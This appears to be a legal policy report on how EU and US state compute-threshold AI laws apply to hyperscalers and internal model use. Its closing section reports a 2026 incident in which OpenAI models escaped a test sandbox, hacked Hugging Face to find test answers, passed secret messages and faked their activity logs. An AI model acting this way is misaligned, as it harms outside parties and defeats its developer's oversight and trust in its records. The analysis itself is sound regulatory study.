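Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the developer of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on the same safety duties.

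Suppose a start-up publishes the weights of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If Microsoft trains it further with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a third of the original compute, Microsoft becomes the developer of the new version. If it adds only 1.5 × 10^25, it normally does not, even though that amount alone exceeds the EU threshold. The Commission describes the one-third rule as indicative, so it could decide otherwise in a particular case.

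If the company does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Few modifications come close to this threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the main training run. The Commission acknowledges that its rule is mainly meant for the future.

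A hyperscaler may also remain responsible for changes that its customers make. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may matter in deciding who has modified the model. If a bank fine-tuned a Google model in this way, the Commission might treat the result as Google's modification.

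Read literally, SB 53 could allow for a frontier model with no frontier developer. The text in AGORA counts the original run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but it does not specify whether the same company must have done both. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. If both amounts count, the total exceeds 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. But the Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10^26 operations.

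A court might instead attribute the whole total to the second company, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the counting rule. The gap should matter less for a hyperscaler that is already a frontier developer because of another model. If it released the combined model, it would probably owe a transparency report, no matter who paid for the earlier training.

### What changes with ownership

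When a start-up rents its machines, the supplier's billing records cover everything the hardware method needs except utilization. A company that owns its machines holds all the figures itself, utilization included. It also holds the only reliable record of the parameter and token counts used in the other method, so an official who asked for both calculations would still be relying on the company's own figures for each.

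Denain and Wu faced a similar problem when they used stock-market filings to estimate what Z.ai and MiniMax spent on computing. MiniMax rents all its computing for research and development, so the cost appears in its filing. Z.ai rents most of its computing but owns some equipment. Its filing lists the fees paid to outside suppliers but does not separately report what it spent on its own hardware for research.

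The owner may even have designed the chips, as Google did with the TPUs it uses to train models. Anyone can compare a claim about the H100 with Nvidia's specifications, but Google itself supplies the peak speed of a TPU.

Outsiders can still estimate how many of these chips exist. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million H100s. At 40% utilization, that many H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half. The shipments therefore show that very large runs are possible, but not whether any company has done one.

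Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. These estimates are totals for whole companies, and most research computing goes into experiments, so they give only a loose upper limit on the compute used to train any one model.

Epoch AI estimates a single model's training compute from published details about its size, data or hardware where it can. Otherwise, it often infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this second method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

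Such estimates could expose a hyperscaler that denied training a model far above the threshold, but could not settle a dispute about a model near it. Epoch also does not use test scores for "reasoning" models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

### How many models exceed each threshold

No complete public count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP appears to exist for December 2026. Epoch's list stops in mid-2025, with 33 models above that threshold and 22 more that Epoch could not rule out. The best substitutes are forecasts from 2025.

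*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Its growth rates imply about 77 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above the American threshold by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030.

The two forecasts use different methods, so the gap between 77 and 30 is only a rough guide. Epoch's figure also leaves out undisclosed models, and a hyperscaler has no need to disclose a model that only its own staff use.

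### Whether compute is a good measure of risk

Critics of compute thresholds point out that developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest. A fixed threshold would then miss models as dangerous as those it once covered.

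Some models may be dangerous with much less training compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, as having systemic risk even though it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. SB 53 doesn't give California the power to designate models below its own compute threshold.

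Compute used after training is also a problem, because a model can perform far better without more training if it works on a question for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to compute used this way.

More training does not always produce a much better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that it did not do much better in assessments than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

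Erben and colleagues accept much of this criticism but defend using thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than every model with a particular ability. Developers have tended to put their efficiency gains into larger models, so the most advanced ones still use the most compute. The EU can also designate smaller models, so it can catch some that the threshold misses.

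This argument is a good defense of compute thresholds, but not of keeping them at their current levels. If more than 200 models pass 10^26 by 2030, that threshold will no longer distinguish frontier models from the rest. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. *The Closing Window* supports lowering thresholds instead, because a threshold meant to catch dangerous abilities has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Both recommendations make sense, but a single threshold cannot both identify frontier models and catch dangerous abilities.

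*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers disagree about compute thresholds: some favor well-designed ones, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside closer measures of risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies.

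### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must recommend to the legislature whether and how to change these definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

The department must consider input from researchers, companies and others, as well as thresholds in federal law and international standards. It must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and let a company determine as early as possible whether the Act covers it. Compute suits both aims because a developer can estimate it before training and compare the estimate with the threshold.

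The Act also calls for definitions that "parties other than the frontier developer" can verify. Outside parties can already check the revenue test for the large hyperscalers, because Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon publish audited accounts. At best, they can check the compute test only for developers that rent from an independent supplier.

The department could recommend adding a test based on the size of a company's computing clusters, as in the 2024 federal proposal. Outsiders could apply it knowing only how many chips a cluster has and how fast they are. It would also cover clusters that never train a model, so it could supplement the compute threshold but not replace it.

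## Which hyperscalers do these laws cover?

The EU's safety duties cover Google, and the state laws very probably do too. The public evidence does not show whether they cover Microsoft, Amazon or Alibaba, because neither these companies nor outside researchers have clearly put the training compute of any of the companies' own models above 10^25 FLOP. Coverage depends on what each company has trained for itself, so running a large cloud, as all four do, does not affect it.

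A published safety framework does not prove that a law covers the company. AI companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to do so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as smaller developers such as Magic and Cohere.

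Whether a company has signed the EU's Code of Practice is a poor guide to whether the EU's safety duties cover it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories, along with small European firms that are unlikely to have trained a model near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A company can sign all three chapters even if the Safety and Security chapter does not yet apply to any of its models. Legal duties also apply to companies that have not signed. Meta, which has no comparable cloud business, is not on the list, but Epoch AI estimates that training its Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

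### Google

Epoch's list of models above the EU threshold includes six from Google: four versions of Gemini, its main family of models, and two video generators. Epoch estimates that training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It gives no figure for the other four but judges them to be above the threshold based on their performance and Google's computing resources. Google does not appear to have published the training compute of any Gemini model.

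All six models came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance with the AI Act. Google's current duties therefore come from newer models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Sexton named as one of seven frontier models in May 2026. No public compute figure exists for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it would be very surprising if Google had trained it with less than a fifth of the compute it used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2023.

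California's threshold is harder to judge. Epoch's list puts only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above 10^26. But the list stops in mid-2025, and Epoch estimates that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Google would only have needed to double the figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra to reach 10^26. It has very probably done so by now, or at least started a training run that will, which is enough under SB 53. This is an inference from Google's resources and its rivals' models, since nobody outside the company has measured how much compute it has used.

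Google trains its models on its own chips and in its own data centers. Its safety document is the *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026. One of its footnotes links to Anthropic's page on complying with SB 53, but Google does not appear to present the document as its SB 53 framework. It doesn't have to, because the Act specifies what a framework must contain but not its title.

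The scope of Google's framework does not quite match the law's. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover all of its frontier models, which the law defines by compute. Google defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities are close to or beyond those of its other models. If Google used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that turned out much weaker than its flagship, the model would still be a frontier model under SB 53, but it might not be under Google's definition.

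Google also gives little detail about who makes decisions. The section on governance is a single paragraph, and elsewhere Google leaves the approval of risky releases to "the appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Google DeepMind and four other developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide.

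### Microsoft

Microsoft long relied on OpenAI for its most capable models, but it now also trains its own. In June 2026, *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven models that Microsoft AI had developed in-house. One of them, MAI-Thinking-1, has been in public preview since August. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes it as medium-sized.

Microsoft has released enough information for a rough estimate of its training compute. According to The Stack, which quotes the model card, Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens. The model has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for each token. The approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives:

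**6 × (3.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP**

Two further stages, which together used about 3.5 trillion tokens, raise the total to roughly 7 × 10^24 operations, or 70% of the EU threshold and 7% of the American one.

This estimate is too close to the EU threshold to show whether the model crosses it. It leaves out reinforcement learning and the calculations that relate each token to the others in a text, which grow as the text gets longer. Together these could plausibly add the 3 × 10^24 operations needed to reach the threshold, but no reasonable correction would bring the total near 10^26. Microsoft has the records to work out the true figure. If it has notified the Commission, the public would not know, because the Commission has not published its list of models.

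Epoch's mid-2025 list also included no Microsoft models, and Microsoft was one of seven developers whose recent models Epoch reviewed exhaustively. But Suleyman expects the compute used for frontier models to grow another thousandfold within three years, and describes Microsoft as building a "superintelligence lab". A successor to MAI-Thinking-1 trained with 15 times its compute would make Microsoft a frontier developer in California as soon as training began. In Illinois, where the law does not expressly count intended compute, Microsoft could argue that it was not covered until the run had passed 10^26 operations.

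Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), revised in February, promises an initial assessment of any model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Because the framework takes its scope from the laws, it avoids the mismatch in Google's document. Under the framework, the executives in charge of Microsoft's AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision on a release. Microsoft does not state which of its models, if any, the laws cover.

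Microsoft's framework sets out four risk levels each for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but when it was written, the company was still studying how to test a model for loss of control and how much of that risk to accept. SB 53 treats a model's escape from control as a catastrophic risk, so a covered developer has to describe its approach to testing for it. Because the law requires only a description, an account of ongoing research might comply, but it would give officials very little to hold Microsoft to.

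Microsoft states in the framework that it operates the infrastructure on which its models train. For these models, then, it has no outside supplier.

### Amazon

Amazon's own models are the Nova family, which it sells through its cloud. In a report on the OECD's AI transparency website, Amazon describes itself as both a developer and a deployer of AI. It presumably trained Nova in its own data centers.

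Neither Amazon nor outside researchers appear to have published a figure for Nova's training compute. Epoch's list contains no Amazon model, but this is weaker evidence than it is for Microsoft. Amazon was not among the seven developers that Epoch reviewed exhaustively, and Epoch could not rule out another 22 models that it believed were below 10^25. None of Sexton's seven frontier models is from Amazon either. If a Nova model had passed 10^25 and Amazon sold it in the EU, Amazon would have to notify the Commission, but outsiders cannot currently tell whether it has.

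Amazon wrote its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* to fulfill the Seoul commitments. According to its OECD report, Amazon assesses Nova against the framework's critical capability thresholds. It is unclear whether Amazon has published a version for SB 53. The existing framework could meet the Act's requirement if it covered all ten subjects the Act lists, including the risks from Amazon's internal use of its models. If no Nova model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, Amazon does not need an SB 53 framework.

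### Alibaba

Alibaba, China's best-known cloud company, develops the Qwen models. Companies can download the weights of many of these models and run them on their own machines. Training Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little below the EU threshold of 10^25. Epoch's list has no Qwen model above that threshold, and there appear to be no public estimates that would show whether Alibaba's newest models exceed it.

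Qwen is already in use in Europe. Huxiu reported in August 2026 that Siemens was building it into its product-management software under an expanded partnership with Alibaba Cloud. The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk depends on compute, so Huxiu was wrong to add that leading Chinese models have the full systemic-risk duties if they have at least 70 billion parameters. Qwen-2.5 72B is larger than that but falls below the compute threshold.

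Alibaba has disclosed less about safety than the three American companies. It is not on the Commission's list of signatories or METR's list of companies with frontier safety policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Alibaba Cloud a D−, the lowest grade among the eight companies it assessed, and placed it among companies with major gaps in risk disclosure and safety frameworks. This does not show that Alibaba has broken the law, because it may not have a model above either threshold.

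### Coverage as of December 2026

None of these companies has to file the federal reports, because the proposed rule never took effect. The table's EU column covers only the duties for models with systemic risk. Companies that sell smaller general-purpose models in the EU have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation.

| Company | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York and Illinois, from January 2027 |
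|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Covered: Gemini models have exceeded 10^25 since 2023 | Covered, very probably: a recent Gemini model should exceed 10^26 | Covered, very probably: same reason |
| Microsoft | Unclear: MAI-Thinking-1 is close to 10^25 | Unclear: no known model is near 10^26, but a larger run may have begun | Unclear: same reason, and Illinois may not count an unfinished run |
| Amazon | Unclear: no compute figure for Nova | Unclear: same reason | Unclear: same reason |
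| Alibaba | Unclear: no compute figure for its newest models | Unclear: same reason | Unclear: same reason; New York also requires a link to the state |
| Any of the four, as host of a customer's training run | Not covered: the customer is the developer | Not covered: same reason | Not covered: same reason |

New York's register should soon make some of these cells clearer. Large developers must register with the state by January 1, and it must publish a list of those that have filed. If Microsoft or Amazon is on the list, the company evidently believes it has trained a frontier model or started to. If one is missing, either it has no such model or it has not complied. California has no register, so a company there can decide that it is below the threshold without telling anyone. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others, lists which companies the law should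 cover among the choices California must make early in implementing it.

### A group's revenue counts, but its compute does not

Each of these four companies earns far more than $500 million a year, so they all exceed SB 53's revenue threshold. A small laboratory that belongs to one of them can exceed it too, because SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. If Amazon bought a laboratory with $5 million in revenue, and the laboratory trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the laboratory would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a framework.

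Counting the revenue of parent and sister companies stops a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by placing its research in a subsidiary with no sales. The subsidiary that trains the model is the developer, and the rest of the group does not become responsible as developers just because its revenue counts.

The Act has no similar rule for compute. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the definition of a frontier developer does not mention affiliates, so two companies in one group could each train part of a model and both stay below the threshold. For example, one Google subsidiary could train a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and pass it to another, which continues with 6 × 10^25. The model would have taken 1.3 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither subsidiary would have used 10^26.

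California could argue that the parent directed both stages and therefore trained the model itself. That seems the better reading if the group planned the two stages as one project, since a company could otherwise avoid the law just by drawing up an internal contract. The case would be harder if the second subsidiary decided on its own, a year later, to improve an existing model.

### Whether a minority stake amounts to control

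Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Under SB 53, an investor is an affiliate of the developer only if it controls the developer, and the Act does not define control.

Its definition of an affiliate closely resembles one in US securities rules. Those rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or some other means. A court might well borrow that test. An investor with most of the votes would normally meet it, but one with a minority would need something more, such as the right to choose most of the directors.

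Microsoft, Amazon and Google do not appear to have the right to direct the management of the developers they invested in. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, but OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the board. Amazon and Google have minority stakes in Anthropic and do not choose most of its directors. All three investors also supply computing power, which gives them bargaining power because a developer cannot easily move a large training run at short notice, but this does not usually amount to a right to direct management.

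Who controls OpenAI or Anthropic makes almost no difference here. Each earns well over $500 million a year, so both are large developers regardless. Even if a court decided that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, Microsoft would not become the developer of OpenAI's models, because the affiliate rule only combines the companies' revenue.

Control matters much more for a small company. Suppose Amazon owns 35% of a start-up that has $40 million in revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Amazon's cloud. If the investment agreement, which the public might never see, lets Amazon choose most of the directors, the start-up probably counts as a large developer, which must publish a framework and send California summaries of risk from internal use. If Amazon has only its shares and one board seat, the start-up probably owes just the basic report at release and reports of any critical safety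 incidents.

### Host and developer in the same building

Epoch lists the largest AI data center it knows of, in New Carlisle, Indiana, under both Anthropic and Amazon. Amazon supplies the computers, and Anthropic uses them.

If Anthropic trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations at New Carlisle, Anthropic would be the frontier developer and Amazon would have no duties for that model. If Amazon then trained a Nova model with 2 × 10^26 operations on some of the same chips in the same building, Amazon would have to publish a framework and a transparency report for it.

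These laws depend on who uses AI chips, not who owns them, which follows from how legislators saw the problem. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill's targets as developers who "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". A company that only hosts developers supplies that power without using it. Ownership data is therefore not enough to work out whom the laws cover. Epoch AI had already estimated who owns the world's AI chips, but it needed a separate project to work out who uses them.

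A frontier developer has to report only incidents involving its own models, even if it also hosts another developer's. Suppose intruders copy the weights of an Anthropic model from New Carlisle, and somebody dies as a result. Anthropic must report this to California within 15 days of discovering it. Amazon does not have to do so, even if Nova makes it a frontier developer. If Amazon's security staff found out first, Anthropic's 15 days would not begin until Anthropic knew. How quickly Amazon had to tell Anthropic would depend on their contract.

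Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud. That does not make Amazon their developer in California, where the developer is whoever trained the model, or in the EU, as long as Anthropic has placed the model on the market there under its own name.

### Joint development

Suppose Microsoft and a start-up jointly plan a training run of 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and each pays for half. SB 53's test depends on how much computing power "the person has used". If each partner has used only its own half, both are at 7 × 10^25 and neither is a frontier developer. But each could equally be said to have used all the computing power, because both trained the model that required it. A court would have good reason to prefer the second reading, since otherwise companies could avoid the law by splitting the cost of a run.

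The partners might instead set up a joint company to train the model. That company would be the developer, and its size under the Act would depend on who controlled it. If each partner held half the votes, each could block decisions but neither could make them alone, and the Act gives no guidance on whether that counts as control. Sending the unfinished weights back and forth would not trigger a transparency report, because the Act does not treat sharing a model mainly for development as deployment.

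Under the European Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a joint project normally counts as the developer, although the consortium itself may sometimes be the developer.

### A model trained for a client

California and EU law can treat different companies as the developer of the same model. Suppose a bank hires Microsoft to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then sells it in Europe and the United States under its own name. In the EU, the bank is the developer, because the AI Act counts companies that have a model developed for them. California's SB 53 refers only to a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model. Microsoft's staff ran the training, so Microsoft looks like the frontier developer under SB 53.

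The bank might also count as a frontier developer, since it ordered the work and so arguably "initiated the training". If both are frontier developers, both may owe a transparency report when the model goes on sale. The Act does not specify how to divide the duties, so they would be wise to settle this in their contract.

If the bank's own engineers trained the model on chips rented from Microsoft, the bank would be the developer under both laws. The developer is harder to identify when the client supplies the data and chooses the goals but the hyperscaler runs most of the process. Microsoft now sells such a service, called frontier tuning. The Stack reports that Microsoft uses the term "hill climbing" for both this service and the method behind its own MAI models.

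### Further training of a partner's model

Most client work starts from an existing model. Suppose OpenAI trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and Microsoft trained it further with 5 × 10^25. Microsoft would have used five times the EU threshold without becoming the model's developer under either law. Its compute is a sixth of the original, less than the one-third the Commission's rule requires, and half of California's threshold.

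Microsoft has adopted the one-third rule in its own framework to trigger an initial assessment. When it does not know how much compute another company used to train a model, it uses the Commission's fallback of about 3.3 × 10^24. Microsoft would therefore have to assess a modest change to a model whose training compute is unknown, but could make a change 15 times larger to the OpenAI model in this example without triggering the same rule.

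### Foreign parents

SB 53 does not distinguish between American and foreign developers. If Alibaba trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in China and a California subsidiary sold access to it, only Alibaba's Chinese company would be a frontier developer, because the subsidiary had not trained anything. The subsidiary would be easier for the state to reach, but it would have no duties under the Act, so the state would have to pursue the company in China.

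If the California subsidiary trained the model itself, it would be the developer. The revenue of the whole Alibaba group would count, so the subsidiary would be a large frontier developer even if it had never made a sale.

If Alibaba supplies Qwen to Siemens for use in Europe, Alibaba is the developer there. If Alibaba had clearly excluded the EU, Siemens would be the developer instead. Siemens would then need to know how much compute Alibaba had used, which only Alibaba could tell it with any certainty.

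## What do the laws reach before a model is released?

No state law requires a developer to announce a training run. Before a release, state officials mostly learn which companies train frontier models and what those companies conclude about the risks of using them internally. A developer should tell the European Commission about a very large model before training or soon after training starts, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that only its developer's staff use.

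### One model at five moments

Suppose that Microsoft has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2028, when every duty in the three state laws is in effect, it sets aside 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 to train a new general-purpose model. Training begins on March 1 and lasts 90 days at 40% utilization, using about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. Engineers in New York help with the training. From June, Microsoft staff, including some in Dublin, use the model, and in December the company puts it on sale in the United States and Europe.

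| Moment | California | New York | Illinois | EU | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute allocated (January) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Notice arguably due within two weeks | At most, the Commission |
| Training begins (March 1) | Publish and follow a framework | The same; register | Arguably nothing yet | Notice due by mid-March; Commission expects risk assessment to start | The Commission; the public, from New York's list of developers |
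| Thresholds passed (March 3 in the EU, March 30 in the US) | Nothing new | Nothing new | Register; publish and follow a framework | Notice late after March 17 | The public, from Illinois's list of developers |
| Internal use (June) | Send risk summaries to the state | The same | The same | Disputed if Microsoft never sells the model | State officials, in confidence |
| Release (December) | Publish a transparency report | The same | The same | All duties apply | The public |

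The state laws require nothing in January because a company becomes a frontier developer only when it starts training. In March, the two states' lists would show that Microsoft had become a large frontier developer, but they would not name the model. Google would probably already be on both lists, so if it did the same thing, the public would learn nothing new until December.

The model's status in March is also uncertain. The text of SB 53 in AGORA defines a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. By March 15, Microsoft's model would have used about half that many. If it caused a serious incident that day, Microsoft could argue that the incident did not involve a frontier model. But the Act also covers a person who has only started to train a frontier model. That makes sense only if an unfinished model can be one, which seems the better reading.

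From June, the states would receive Microsoft's confidential summaries of risk from internal use. California must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Its law lets officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but does not mention passing on the summaries. The New York State Senate's text lets the state office share both incident reports and summaries with other government bodies.

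Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticize restrictions on sharing. They argue that assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information about national security, and that a state agency with limited authority can do little with them on its own.

If Microsoft decided in November to keep the model for itself, it would never have to publish a transparency report, and the public might never learn that the model existed. Even models that are released can spend a long time inside the company first. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

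### Why EU law is unclear before release

The AI Act's duties apply to a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. But the notice the Act requires can be due before training starts, when the company may not have decided whether to sell the model.

The European Commission deals with this by counting a model's lifecycle from its main training run, also called pre-training. Under Recital 114 of the Act, developers should manage systemic risks throughout that lifecycle. On this reading, Microsoft would have to assess the model's risks from March 1, nine months before the sale.

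Article 2(8), however, excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reads this exclusion as covering pre-training and the later training that prepares a model for use.

For a model intended for the market, the Commission probably has the better argument. Recital 112 is about developers knowing before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. It would have little point if they had no duties until they sold the model. But the EU's Court of Justice has the final say and could give more weight to Article 2(8).

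### A model that never leaves the company

The harder case is a model that Microsoft never sells. Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes four relevant statements:

- If a developer builds its model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties do not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
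- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market.

The argument for covering Microsoft's model starts with the difference between a model and an AI system. To use the model, Microsoft's staff need a system around it, with an interface and perhaps access to code and other tools. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a company does this when it gives such a system to its own staff in the EU. Under recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market. The exception for internal processes would not help Microsoft, because its model has systemic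 risk.

Pistillo adds that excluding these models would be strange, because the Act could then apply to an internal tool built on a weak, specialized model but not to one built on the company's most capable model.

The argument is harder to make if all the model's users work outside the EU. But the Act also applies to some AI systems whose output people use in the EU, so a court might still find a connection if, for example, staff in Seattle used the model to write software for European customers.

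The case against coverage rests on the wording of Article 2, which refers to placing AI systems on the market or putting them into service, but only to placing general-purpose models on the market. The Act defines placing on the market as a first supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and letting employees use a model does not look like supplying it to a market. A recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack, and a court could read "relevant obligations" as meaning only those that already apply.

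The recital therefore favors coverage more clearly than the articles do. Pistillo, who leans toward coverage, still calls the question open.

### The exemption for scientific research

Microsoft might argue instead that its model is a research tool. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". If this covered a company's research on its own AI, it could exempt models that help design their successors, which are among the internal models that worry safety researchers most.

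Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, partly because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research to develop products. The Act defines neither, so he looks to the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than a metric ton of a substance a year, while product research can take place in a full-scale factory. By analogy, an experiment on a small, isolated system might be exempt, but using a model across a company to build its next commercial product would not be.

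Other scholars compare the exemption with the EU's data protection law, where scientific research has a broader meaning. Recital 159 of that law includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research, all of which an AI company does. By this comparison, Microsoft could reasonably claim the exemption for a model it built and used only to study new training methods.

Even the broad view would not help much with the general-purpose model in the example, because research is not its only purpose. It also drafts contracts for Microsoft's lawyers and answers questions for the sales staff.

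### Why internal use matters more at a hyperscaler

A start-up usually has to sell access to a model to recover the cost of training it, so it will eventually become subject to the duties that apply at release. A hyperscaler can instead recover the cost by improving products it already sells, and it has the chips to run the model for many thousands of employees.

Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, on its Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind, the agent made Google's data centers, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Google did not need to sell access to AlphaEvolve to get these benefits.

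Internal use is also harder to distinguish from release at a company with many products. Suppose Microsoft used its model to write code for Windows, but customers could not send the model requests. The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Customers would be using Windows, not the model, so Microsoft could argue that it had not deployed the model and owed no transparency report. In the EU, the exception for internal processes would not apply if the model had become essential to making Windows, so the model could count as placed on the market even if it had no systemic risk.

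In California, a large developer's framework and risk summaries must still cover internal use, but SB 53 does not define "internal use." A company could argue that it was only testing a model, not using it, and leave the tests out of its summaries.

A company that follows the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must give more detail. It must tell the AI Office how it has used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Microsoft has signed the Code, but whether the Code's commitments apply to a model Microsoft never sells depends on the same dispute about the AI Act.

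### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. OpenAI later said another, more capable model was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public knew about the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it.

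The Act's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and three of them require serious harm:

| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | Nothing known | Any sign that someone took or changed a frontier model's weights, and a death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
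| Loss of control | The models left the environment meant to contain them | A death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | The models got around OpenAI's controls | Clear evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The only close question is whether the models met the deception requirement, which is that they used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task.

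Later evidence makes deception more likely. In late August, after the hearing, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. They found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article.

The Act also excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task, not to provoke the models into deceiving OpenAI or attacking a real company, so the exclusion arguably does not apply.

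The remaining requirement is that the deception show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody, caused limited financial harm and fell far short of the scale of disaster the Act describes. But the Act lists unsupervised cyberattacks as one route to such a disaster, and these models had just carried one out. The state's conclusion is defensible, but the evidence published in August makes it less certain than it was at the hearing.

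Arnold and Llerena also object that the test requires a developer to report an incident only if it reveals a greater risk, although officials may need a detailed report to judge whether it does.

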